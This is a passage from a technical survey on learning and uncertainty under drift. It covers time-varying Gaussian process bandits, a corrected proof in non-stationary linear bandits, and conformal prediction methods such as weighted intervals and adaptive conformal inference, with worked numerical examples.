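Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, adapt GP-UCB to a function that drifts according to

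next function = √(1 − ε) × current function + √ε × g

At every step, g is a new random function drawn from the same Gaussian process. The drift rate ε ranges from 0, where the function never changes, to 1, where every step brings an unrelated function. The square roots keep the overall variance constant because the squared weights, 1 − ε and ε, sum to 1.

After j steps, the correlation between the old and new values at an input is (1 − ε)^{j/2}. The model is therefore equivalent to a GP with the kernel

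k(x, x′) × (1 − ε)^{|t − t′|/2}

where t and t′ are the times of the two values. The formulas for the mean and variance keep their form, but an old reading now has a smaller kernel value with the present.

Suppose the learner has one reading at an input, with a noise variance of 0.01 and a prior variance of 1. If the model ignores time, the posterior variance at that input is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.01, however old the reading is. If the model includes a drift rate of 0.01 and the reading is 100 steps old, the kernel factor is 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, and the posterior variance is 1 − 0.605² ÷ 1.01, or about 0.64.

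| Age of the reading in steps | Kernel factor | Variance with time ignored | Variance with time included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.605 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.081 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If the function drifts this way and the reading is 100 steps old, the nominal 95 per cent interval that ignores time contains the current value in only about 17 per cent of cases, while the interval that includes time contains it in 95 per cent. The time-aware kernel also restores exploration, because an option that the learner stops choosing gradually regains its full bonus.

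Bogunovic and colleagues call the resulting algorithm TV-GP-UCB. They compare it with R-GP-UCB, which ignores time but discards all its data at regular intervals. In one test, 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory recorded data for five days. Every ten minutes the learner could read one sensor, and its regret was the difference between that temperature and the highest one in the building at that moment. The researchers used the first three days to set the kernel, the drift rate (0.03) and the reset period (15 steps), and the last two days for the test. TV-GP-UCB had the lowest regret. Ordinary GP-UCB did well at first but ended up barely better than choosing sensors at random.

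In a second test, the learner looked for the fastest traffic among 50 sensors on a California highway. TV-GP-UCB beat GP-UCB on most days, and the two were about equal on a few. Each day had only 84 steps, so GP-UCB had little time to accumulate stale data, and on some days the fastest places hardly changed.

### Why regret grows in proportion to time

No algorithm can bring the average regret per step to zero under constant drift. Bogunovic and colleagues prove this by considering a learner that knows the whole previous function exactly before each choice, which is more than any real learner could know. Its best choice is the previous peak, because the expected new function is the old one multiplied by √(1 − ε). But the random function g added at each step usually slopes at that peak, so the new function is higher slightly to one side.

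For a single input variable, let m be the slope of g at the old peak and L a limit on the curvature of both functions. Moving a small distance h in the uphill direction would have gained at least

√ε × m × h − L × h²

This lower bound on the loss is largest at h = √ε m / (2L), where it is ε m² / (4L). With ε = 0.01, m = 1 and L = 1, the learner loses at least 0.0025 at that step. The expected loss per step is at least proportional to ε, so the regret over the run is at least proportional to Tε.

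This learner has perfect data about the past, so better uncertainty estimates could not eliminate the loss. In Iten and colleagues' work on robots, average regret can approach zero only because the changes they consider slow down over time.

The proven upper bounds on regret are much higher than Tε. For the squared-exponential kernel, Bogunovic and colleagues bound the average regret per step at order ε^{1/6} for TV-GP-UCB and ε^{1/8} for R-GP-UCB. Halving these bounds would require drift 64 times slower for TV-GP-UCB and 256 times slower for R-GP-UCB. R-GP-UCB, which resets periodically, has the weaker bound because it still uses the formulas for a fixed function between resets.

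### A constant confidence bonus

GP-UCB normally increases β over time, roughly in proportion to log t, because the usual proof requires every confidence interval to be correct at every step. In a longer run, the permitted chance of failure at each step is smaller, so β has to be larger.

Mandl and Kekkonen (2026) show in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* that β can stay constant in Bogunovic and colleagues' drift model. They let the intervals fail with a small, fixed probability at each step. When one fails, the learner loses at most the difference between the function's highest and lowest values. These failures add a loss proportional to T, which would spoil the guarantee if the function were fixed, but a loss of that order is unavoidable anyway under constant drift. Exploration doesn't require β to grow either, because the time-aware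 kernel makes s(x) rise again at inputs that the learner ignores.

They also prove a better upper bound on average regret per step, of order ε^{1/4} for the squared-exponential kernel. Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound halves when drift is 16 times slower. It is still far above the lower bound, which is proportional to ε.

Mandl and Kekkonen simulated a grid of 400 options for 10,000 steps, with 100 repetitions. On such a grid, a Kalman filter can compute the GP exactly, with the drift rate setting its process noise. The table shows the β with the lowest regret for three drift rates. The last column gives the coverage of the interval within √β standard deviations of the mean.

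| Drift rate ε | Best β | √β | Coverage of ±√β s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.12 | 1.46 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 4.34 | 2.08 | 96% |
| 0.001 | 6.36 | 2.52 | 99% |

Slower drift favours a larger β because what the learner discovers stays useful for longer. The bonus need not be larger, since s(x) is usually smaller when old data remain informative. So no single confidence level is best for exploration, even when the intervals are calibrated.

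A broad range of constant β values had lower regret than a commonly used growing schedule, β = 0.8 log(4t), which reaches about 8.5 at step 10,000. The simulated functions followed the assumed drift model exactly, and the algorithm knew the true drift rate. Mandl and Kekkonen call removing that requirement an important open problem. They also don't claim the guarantee usually given for a fixed function, where s(x) would not rise again.

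### Resets triggered by a surprising payoff

Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, avoid the need for a drift rate. Their algorithm, ET-GP-UCB, assumes a fixed function until a payoff contradicts it. It then deletes all its data except the contradicting payoff and starts again. After each try, it checks whether the payoff y satisfies

|y − μ(x)| > c × (s(x) + σ)

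where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The multiplier is

c = √(2 log(π² m² / 3δ))

Here m is the number of steps since the last reset, and π is the usual constant. If the function is fixed and the model is right, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. Brunzema and colleagues set δ to 0.1 in all their main experiments.

Suppose the noise variance is 0.05, so σ is 0.22, and the last reset was 50 steps ago. Then c is 4.76, and if s(x) is 0.1, the threshold is about 1.54. The function's own standard deviation is 1, so a single payoff reveals only a large change. As s(x) shrinks towards zero, the threshold falls to about 1.06, and the noise term keeps it from falling further. Overconfidence therefore makes this algorithm somewhat quicker to detect a conflict, whereas it makes a Kalman filter slower to correct its estimate.

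Brunzema and colleagues compared ET-GP-UCB with several other methods on three tests from work by Deng and colleagues. The table gives the average total regret. The row for sliding windows and age weighting shows the result for whichever did better in each test.

| Method | Two sudden changes | Slow change | Stock prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 704.6 | 136.0 | 11,462 |
| Periodic resets | 312.5 | 153.9 | 45,362 |
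| Sliding window or age weighting | 233.2 | 111.6 | 11,461 |
| ET-GP-UCB | 55.8 | 86.3 | 2,484 |

ET-GP-UCB had less than a quarter of the regret of the next-best method in the tests with sudden changes and stock prices. Its lead was smaller when change was slow. Periodic resets did worse than ignoring time in two of the tests, because they also discard data that are still valid.

These figures depend on the noise settings. Brunzema and colleagues reduced the noise variance in the two artificial tests from 1 to 0.1 because they considered the original level unrealistically high. With the original noise, their algorithm detected the second sudden change only about half the time, but it still beat periodic resets and the sliding window. For the stock-price test, they also rescaled the prices and lowered the assumed noise. With the original settings, the ranking of the methods changed with the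 random seed, so those results did not show which method was better.

ET-GP-UCB also had lower regret than TV-GP-UCB on the laboratory temperatures. TV-GP-UCB assumes a constant rate of change, but the temperatures change more at some times of day than at others. In another test, the learner tuned the controller of a cart that balances a pole, and the friction in the bearing suddenly rose by a factor of 2.5. ET-GP-UCB again did best, averaged over 50 runs. When the function drifted at a constant rate and TV-GP-UCB was given that rate, it served as the reference for the best achievable performance.

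The test's main weakness is that it checks only the option the learner has just tried. If option B from the earlier example improves while the learner keeps picking A, every payoff from A agrees with the model and the test never detects the change. Brunzema and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It is less serious in their artificial data, which follow Bogunovic and colleagues' drift model. In that model the whole function changes at the same rate, so a large change at the tried option usually comes with changes elsewhere. A market in which one neglected product suddenly becomes popular would be a harder case.

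### A gap in the proofs for linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each option is a list of numbers x, and its average payoff is the sum of these numbers multiplied by unknown weights θ. A shop might describe a product by its price and size, for example, and the weights would reflect customers' tastes. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, let the weights drift and estimate them from the most recent w payoffs. The part of the estimate's error that is due to drift is

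V⁻¹ Σ xₛ xₛᵀ (θₛ − θ_now)

The sum runs over the steps s in the window. The matrix V is the sum of all xₛ xₛᵀ plus λ times the identity matrix, where λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable.

Cheung and colleagues claimed that the error caused by drift is never larger than the total change in the weights within the window. This can be false when there are several weights. It is true for a single weight, because the estimate is then a kind of average of old and new values and cannot lie outside their range.

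The robot with two motors from the previous section shows where the argument fails. Its old commands were (1, 0), its new ones were (0.8, 0.6), and the left motor's strength had fallen by 1. With many records of each kind, the matrix that turns this change into an error in the estimate is

| | Change in left motor | Change in right motor |
|---|---|---|
| Error in left motor's estimate | 1 | 0 |
| Error in right motor's estimate | −1.33 | 0 |

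The proof relied on a limit on the matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that stays on the same line. Eigenvalues limit the stretching of every vector only if the matrix is symmetric. This one isn't, so the error can exceed the change even though the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. For example, the matrix turns the change (1, 0), of length 1, into the error (1, −1.33), of length 1.67. If the new commands had been (0.995, 0.1), almost parallel to the old ones, the error would have had length 10.

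Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, trace the flaw from Cheung and colleagues' lemma to *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), to an early version of their own paper, and to a method by Kim and Tewari that randomly perturbs the data. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) also reports that three later papers repeated the error. It attributes the error to a faulty argument that a certain matrix is positive semi-definite, meaning that the matrix never turns a vector by more than a right angle. The robot's matrix lacks this property, since it turns (1, 1) into (1, −1.33).

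Zhao and colleagues repair the proof by multiplying the drift term by a factor that grows with the square root of the window length. The table shows the effect for a run of T = 1,000,000 steps with a variation budget of P = 1, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of weights.

| | Original proof | Repaired proof |
|---|---|---|
| Regret for a window of w steps | wP + T/√w | w^{3/2} P + T/√w |
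| Best window | (T/P)^{2/3} = 10,000 | (T/P)^{1/2} = 1,000 |
| Regret with the best window | T^{2/3} P^{1/3}, about 10,000 | T^{3/4} P^{1/4}, about 32,000 |

The repair doesn't change which option the algorithms choose for a given window, because the drift term, like D in the robot's bound, is the same for every option. But the best window in the repaired proof is a tenth as long. Cheung and colleagues had also proved that no algorithm can do better than the order of T^{2/3} P^{1/3}, so their upper bound seemed to show that their algorithm was nearly optimal. The repaired proof doesn't establish this, though the algorithm may still perform better than the repaired bound.

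Zhao and colleagues show that periodic resets achieve the same corrected bound as sliding windows and age weighting. Resets are also simpler, because the program can update a few running totals instead of storing individual payoffs.

A separate error concerned Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible payoff for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (2024) reports that a proof by Trovò and colleagues used an invalid limit on the number of steps at which the window contains few payoffs from the best option. Such a limit is hard to justify because a learner that wrongly considers the best option poor can leave it untried for a long time, which is also why UCB-1 fails after a change.

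### Widening the confidence regions

Some learners' actions also change their surroundings, as when a robot moves from one room to another. An optimistic learner of this kind keeps a set of plausible rules for how actions lead from one situation to the next, called a confidence region, and plans as if the most favourable rules in the set were true.

*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) combines a sliding window with confidence widening, which makes the confidence regions larger than the noise in the data requires. The paper contrasts this with the common belief that optimistic algorithms should use as little optimism as possible.

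Extra width can help a robot find an open corridor. Suppose two corridors connect two rooms, and exactly one is open each day. On Monday the robot repeatedly tries the left corridor and finds it blocked. On Tuesday the left corridor opens and the right one closes, and the robot repeatedly tries the right one. Its window now contains accurate records of both corridors being blocked, although they were never both blocked on the same day. With narrow confidence regions, the robot plans as if it could not leave the room. Wider regions include the possibility that a corridor is open, so the robot may try again.

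The algorithm has low dynamic regret when the window is suitable and the variation budgets are known. A second algorithm achieves the same guarantee but doesn't require the budgets to be known. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a fuller account, including numerical experiments and a discussion of inventory control, where an approach without widening is possible.

Widening changes which movements the learner treats as possible, so it can influence the learner's plans, which the drift term in the error bound for robots cannot do.

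### The cost of not knowing the drift rate

Most of these methods require knowing how fast the world changes to set a window, a discount or a kernel. If P is unknown, a fixed window of √T steps, as Zhou and Shroff choose, gives a repaired bound of about (1 + P) T^{3/4} for linear bandits. In a run of 1,000,000 steps, this bound exceeds T once P is above about 32. It then guarantees nothing, because the learner can't lose more than a fixed amount per step anyway.

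Cheung and colleagues' bandit-over-bandit method learns the window length too. It divides the run into blocks and uses one window length from a list in each block. It treats each length as an option whose payoff is the total payoff from a block that uses it. It chooses among the lengths with EXP3, a randomised rule that favours options with good past results but keeps trying the others.

In the original analysis, not knowing P raised the bound from the order of T^{2/3} P^{1/3} to T^{3/4} P^{1/4}. The repair raised the bound for a known P to the same level, and Zhao and colleagues prove this bound for a version of their own algorithm that doesn't require P as an input. The bounds for known and unknown P are therefore now the same, apart from constants and logarithms, though a better proof for a known P could separate them again. The method selects window lengths by the payoffs they bring,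 so it does not ensure that the resulting confidence intervals are correct.

In Brunzema and colleagues' regret bound for ET-GP-UCB, the main term is three times as large as in Bogunovic and colleagues' bound for periodic resets. To prove their bound, Brunzema and colleagues assume that the GP's standard deviation s(x) never falls below that of the noise. This seems to be wrong, because in the first section's example a single reading with a noise variance of 0.25 reduced s² to 0.2. The factor of three is therefore doubtful. The bound also depends on the average time between resets, which they could not calculate in advance.

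Simulations show more directly how a wrong drift rate affects regret. Bogunovic and colleagues ran TV-GP-UCB for 200 steps on functions with a true rate of 0.01. Overestimating the rate increased regret only slowly. A slight underestimate did little harm, but beyond a certain point regret rose rapidly, and it was highest when the algorithm assumed no drift. It is safer to assume too much change than too little, as with the Kalman filter's process noise.

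A designer can also estimate the drift rate from earlier data by maximum likelihood, as Bogunovic and colleagues did for the temperature and traffic sensors. They could use readings from all the sensors, but a learner that gets readings only from the options it picks has much less evidence about the others. If it made those picks using an estimate of the drift rate that was too low, it has the fewest recent readings of the options it neglected.

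## Prediction intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction takes the predictions of any model, such as a Gaussian process or a neural network, and sets the width of the interval from the model's errors on data outside its training set. Unlike the estimates in the earlier cases, it does not depend on a probability model or on disagreement among networks, and its coverage guarantee holds even when the predictions are poor. But the guarantee requires old and new data to come from the same distribution, so drift breaks it.

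A conformal interval is for the next outcome, noise included. Its width therefore doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic.

### Ranking the errors

Split conformal prediction is the simplest version. For a target share of misses α, it has four steps:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Predict the n outcomes in the other, held-out part, and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and let q be the error at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
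4. For a new input, state the interval as the prediction ± q.

Suppose the van's program holds out 19 trips and α is 0.1. The rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 4 minutes and the program predicts 21 minutes for the next trip, the interval runs from 17 to 25 minutes. With fewer than nine held-out trips, the rank would exceed the number of errors, and the interval would be infinite. A poor model has larger errors, so its intervals are wider, but their coverage is the same.

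Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. It refits the model with each candidate value for the new outcome and keeps the candidates whose errors are not unusually large. This uses the data more efficiently but takes far more computation.

### Where the proof uses exchangeability

Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are too, even though each card changes what can come next.

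*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof of the guarantee. In the van's case, there are 20 errors in total, 19 from the old trips and one from the new trip. The interval misses only if the new error is larger than the 18th smallest old one, which puts it among the two largest of the 20. If the errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so the probability of a miss is at most 2/20, or 10 per cent.

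Only the step that says all ranks are equally likely uses exchangeability. The rest is counting and holds for any 20 numbers. If a lane closure makes every new error larger than all the old ones, the new error always has rank 20 and the interval always misses.

Fang (2026) points out in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that the guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets. For one particular set of 19 errors, the true coverage typically differs from 90 per cent by about 6.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 points for a set of 999. More held-out data therefore make the interval more reliable if nothing changes. After a change, more old data only bring q closer to the value that was right before it, although q doesn't shrink towards zero as the standard deviation of a Gaussian process does.

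### A 90 per cent interval after a change

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With plenty of held-out data, the 90 per cent interval is the prediction ± 1.645. The table shows the interval's coverage if the error distribution then changes.

| New errors | Coverage of ±1.645 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% |
| Mean shifts by 1 standard deviation | 74% |
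| Mean shifts by 2 standard deviations | 36% |
| Spread doubles | 59% |
| Spread halves | 99.9% |

The last row shows that drift can also make intervals too wide. Barber and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance whether drift will make them too wide or too narrow.

When data arrive in order, forecasters often use the errors of their own earlier forecasts in place of a held-out set. This can fail when the data drift, as with the sensor whose value rises by 0.01 per step. If the program predicts each reading by the average of all earlier ones, its errors grow from about 0 to 50 over 10,000 readings. Nine tenths of them are below 45, so the conformal interval is about ±45, far wider than the ±1.645 needed for noise alone. Yet the interval misses nearly every new reading, because the newest error is always among the largest.

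### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber and colleagues limit how much coverage conformal prediction can lose on any data. They also allow each past error i to have a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. The new point has weight 1. The bound is

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Z is the sequence of data, including the new point, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new point and point i swapped. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is 0 and no coverage is lost.

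For independent data, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of point i and the new point. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step and the weights are equal, the bound is εn, so the guarantee weakens as old data accumulate. For ε = 0.0001, the bound is 1 percentage point with 100 past errors, 10 points with 1,000, and 100 points with 10,000, which leaves no guarantee.

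Weighting recent errors more heavily prevents this. If each error's weight is ρ raised to the power of its age in steps, the bound is 2ε/(1 − ρ), regardless of the record's length. For ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, that is 2 points. If there was a sudden change k steps ago, the bound is ρᵏ. With the same ρ, that is about 37 points after 100 steps and 5 points after 300.

The weighted interval uses a share of weight instead of a rank, so q is the smallest value for which the past errors up to q have at least a share 1 − α of the total weight. That total includes the new point's weight, which is assigned to an infinitely large error. With ρ = 0.99, the past weights sum to at most 99, so the new point always has at least 1 per cent of the total. A 90 per cent interval is finite in a long record, but a 99.5 per cent interval is always infinite. If all past weights were zero, no coverage would be lost,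 but every interval would be infinite.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each old point by how much more common its input has become. This requires knowing how the distribution of inputs has changed, and it corrects for covariate shift but not concept drift. The fixed weights of Barber and colleagues don't require this knowledge, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) emphasizes that they don't reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable. However, they leave q dependent on fewer effective observations, so it varies more.

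### The model has to forget too

For the sensor, weights with ρ = 0.99 raise coverage from almost zero to about 83 per cent. The bound on the loss of coverage is 40 points, which is very conservative here. But the interval is now about ±51, because the prediction is still 50 too low and the interval has to be wide enough to include the new reading.

It is better for the model to discard old readings as well. If the program predicts with the average of the last 27 readings, the window with the lowest error in the earlier example, its errors have the same distribution at every step. Ordinary conformal prediction then gives intervals of about ±1.69, which cover 90 per cent of readings in the long run. This method doesn't require the drift rate, because the past errors already include the effect of a steady drift. It works only while the drift continues at the same rate.

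Barber and colleagues compared such remedies on artificial data and on Australian electricity records. The artificial data had 2,000 points and a linear relation between four inputs and the outcome. In one test, the relation changed abruptly after points 500 and 1,500, and in the other it changed gradually. The electricity data record transfers between New South Wales and Victoria over two and a half years. All methods used full conformal prediction with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Each cell gives the coverage and the average interval width.

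| Method | Sudden changes | Gradual drift | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights throughout | 83.5%, 5.99 | 83.8%, 3.73 | 85.2%, 0.565 |
| Recent errors weighted more | 88.4%, 6.83 | 88.8%, 4.29 | 89.0%, 0.606 |
| Recent errors weighted more, also in fitting the model | 90.6%, 4.13 | 90.7%, 3.45 | 89.3%, 0.527 |

On the shuffled electricity records, the method with equal weights covered 89.9 per cent of outcomes. The shuffled data contain the same outcomes, so the loss of coverage in the original data came from their order. In the test with sudden changes, the third method's intervals were briefly too wide after each change, because the model had already adapted but the errors from before the change still had some weight.

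Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, extended the comparison to three other real data sets: the hourly concentration of fine particles in Beijing's air, the number of bicycles hired on each of 731 days, and the electricity used by household appliances. They also tested a tracker that stores no past errors. It keeps a single value of q, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly after a hit.

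| Method | Beijing air | Bicycle hire | Appliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model nor interval forgets | 88.3%, 191 | 74.0%, 3,640 | 92.0%, 356 |
| Only the interval forgets | 89.9%, 196 | 83.6%, 4,078 | 90.6%, 309 |
| Both forget | 90.0%, 148 | 86.2%, 3,190 | 91.1%, 286 |
| Model forgets, tracker sets q | 89.4%, 148 | 77.3%, 2,512 | 92.9%, 364 |

On the air data, reducing the influence of older data on the model narrowed the intervals by about a quarter at nearly the same coverage. Bicycle hire was the hardest case because demand had a strong trend and the record was short. Even weighted full conformal intervals recomputed from the whole history, which took much more computation, covered only 86.7 per cent of outcomes there.

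Chrétien and colleagues conclude that forgetting in the model matters more than how q is calculated. The bicycle data are a partial exception, since the tracker fell almost 9 points behind the other method with a forgetting model. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also found an advantage in updating the model. In simulated streams of 10,000 steps, a continually updated linear model gave narrower intervals than models trained in advance, while coverage over 100-step windows stayed near the target.

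A fixed window of past errors is an alternative to decaying weights. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) sets q from the most recent forecast errors and derives the window length that minimizes the deviation from the target coverage. The best length varies with how strongly successive data points depend on each other and how fast the data drift, so this method too replaces the exact guarantee with one that relies on assumptions about how the data change.

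### Adjusting the level after each outcome

Weights chosen in advance don't respond to misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome. Their method, ACI, states each interval with a working level αₜ in place of the target α:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level when 10 per cent of the intervals miss.

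The method guarantees long-run coverage for any sequence of data. Once αₜ falls below 0, the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ can never fall below −γ. Adding up all the updates from a start at αₜ = 0.1 then gives

number of misses in T steps ≤ 0.1T + (0.1 + γ)/γ = 0.1T + 21

There can be at most 121 misses in 1,000 steps and at most 1,021 in 10,000. The guarantee of Gibbs and Candès also limits how far the share of misses can fall below the target. After T steps the shortfall is at most 181/T, which is 18.1 percentage points for 1,000 steps and 1.8 for 10,000.

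Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of share prices, measured as the squared daily return. The forecasts came from a standard financial model refitted every day to the last 1,250 trading days. They divided each error by the predicted volatility before ranking it. A version with a fixed level of 0.1 used the same model and window, so it also discarded old data. But its coverage moved far from 90 per cent at times, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected from chance.

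Their main comparison used four of the 12 shares they examined, all ones where the fixed level had clearly failed, but ACI did well on all 12. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days. A month of misses would lower that average by only about 4 points, so a short failure could go unnoticed. ACI's coverage varied much more when they ranked the errors without dividing by the predicted volatility, because errors are then larger in volatile periods and αₜ has to move further each time.

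In a second test, they predicted vote totals for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone from east to west, to imitate the order in which results arrive. Coverage fell with the fixed level whenever the results moved to a new time zone, but stayed close to 90 per cent with ACI.

In a harder test on the same election, Barber and colleagues predicted the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties farther west from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone, without seeing any western results. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3 per cent of the western results. Giving more weight to counties with similar populations in 2016 raised this to 82.0 per cent, and using the weights in the model as well raised it to 84.0 per cent. Weighting recovered only part of the lost coverage here, but it can help before any new outcomes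 arrive, whereas ACI needs those outcomes to make any correction.

### The delay before a correction

ACI corrects the level only after intervals have missed. If the spread of normally distributed errors doubles and the program keeps ranking new errors against the old ones, coverage falls from 90 to 59 per cent at once. With γ = 0.005, ACI then takes about 70 steps on average to raise coverage to 75 per cent. A larger γ speeds up the recovery but makes the widths fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

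Gibbs and Candès prove a bound on errors at a single step, but only for a fixed model and a simplified, statistically stable process of change. The best step size γ for this bound is √(2c), where c is the average change per step in the level that would give exact coverage. Even with c = 0.0001 and otherwise ideal conditions, the bound allows the probability of a miss to differ from the 10 per cent target by a root-mean-square average of about 12 percentage points.

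The method also needs the outcome at every step, but in a hospital the outcome may not be known for months. Gibbs and Candès leave late or batched outcomes as an open problem.

*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) describes ACI and its successors as reactive and proposes a method that tries to anticipate changes. The paper reports better coverage on series of up to 300 steps, where methods that learn patterns in past errors have too little data. The method still has to react to changes that the model can't predict.

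### Long-run coverage and coverage at a given moment

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes ACI's guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to average coverage over the stream. Useless intervals can satisfy it. Suppose a program keeps a fixed set of held-out errors, and after a change every new error is larger than all of them. If αₜ starts at 0.1, the next 23 intervals miss the outcome, which makes αₜ negative and the intervals infinite. When αₜ rises back to 0, the interval is finite again and misses. Nine infinite intervals then follow each miss. Long-run coverage is exactly 90 per cent, although no finite interval after the change contains the outcome.

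Average coverage can also stay near its target despite a long run of misses, if a long easy period comes first. If new errors are smaller than every held-out error for 1,800 steps, αₜ rises from 0.1 to 1. If the errors then become larger than every held-out error, ACI misses 223 times in a row before its intervals become infinite. Average coverage over those 2,023 steps is 89 per cent. A program can avoid both extremes by updating its model and its set of errors, as Gibbs and Candès did in their tests.

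Regular patterns can go unnoticed even with such updates. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data*, calculated ACI's coverage for each hour of the day on household electricity demand and outdoor temperature. The table shows the average distance of hourly coverage from 90 per cent, in percentage points. One forecaster repeats the value from an earlier cycle, and the other is a regression refitted as data arrive. The last column is for a method that gives more weight to errors from similar hours.

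| Data and forecaster | ACI | Expected from chance | Similar hours weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, repeated value | 6.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Electricity, regression | 5.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Temperature, repeated value | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Temperature, regression | 6.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

ACI's overall coverage was close to the target. But if errors peak every evening, the misses widen the intervals for the following hours, when errors may be small again.

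Opoku and Banahene designed a more elaborate method that weights past errors by how similar the recent fluctuations were to current ones. In an earlier version of their paper, they reported that its intervals were narrower than ACI's by 28 per cent for electricity and 42 per cent for temperature. They withdrew these claims after finding that their method had used a better forecast than ACI. With the same forecast and step size, the widths differed by at most 0.43 per cent on these data, and the new method's intervals were 5.5 to 6.2 per cent wider on financial data. Differences in width between other published methods may also come from the forecasts they use.

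Fang proves that no method with finite intervals can guarantee a low probability of a miss at every step if the data can change without restriction. The change can come just after the program has stated its interval, as in the example of two worlds with the same record. Fang instead controls the average of these probabilities. The observed share of misses can fall below this average by luck, so the method adds a margin to the count of misses before it updates αₜ. It also holds back a reserve for the misses that occur before ACI adapts. With high probability, the average since the start then stays below the target at every step.

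The same approach works for an average over recent steps, but short windows make the intervals very wide. If the true probability of a miss were 14 per cent, 20 hits in a row would still occur about 5 per cent of the time, so 20 hits are too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below 10 per cent. Fang finds that the extra width disappears in the long run if the window keeps growing fast enough, but not if its length is fixed.

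## Classifiers kept in use for years

Adaptive conformal inference corrects its intervals after each miss, so it has to know every outcome. Many classifiers don't get that feedback. *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a factory that replaces its human inspectors with a model trained on their past verdicts. Worn machines or new raw materials can make the model outdated, but the factory no longer has a steady supply of correct labels to check it against.

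The most common uncertainty estimate for a classifier is its confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it chooses.

### When only the correct labels change

A trained classifier is a fixed function, so it always gives the same input the same label and the same confidence. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of outputs, even if the correct labels change. A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs then receives data with the same distribution before and after the change. If it raised false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks before, it will raise alarms in 1 per cent of weeks afterwards.

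Suppose a classifier sorts cases into two classes with 95 per cent confidence and is right 95 per cent of the time. Then the correct label flips for a random 30 per cent of cases. The classifier is still right in 95 per cent of the other cases, but in only 5 per cent of the flipped ones:

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

Accuracy has fallen to 68 per cent, but stated confidence is still 95 per cent. If the classifier is an ensemble, its networks agree just as often as before. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes methods that estimate accuracy from a classifier's confidence before the true labels arrive. In this example, they would still estimate accuracy at 95 per cent. The paper lists concept drift as one of their blind spots.

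Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, states the limit as a theorem that also covers cases where the inputs change somewhat. A monitor receives a batch of uncertainty scores and has to decide whether it comes from before or after the change. Its balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the old batches it classifies correctly and the new batches it classifies correctly. The bound is

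balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + δ)

where δ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the input batches before and after the change. If δ is 0, no monitor does better than a coin flip. If δ is 0.1, the best possible monitor reaches at most 55 per cent.

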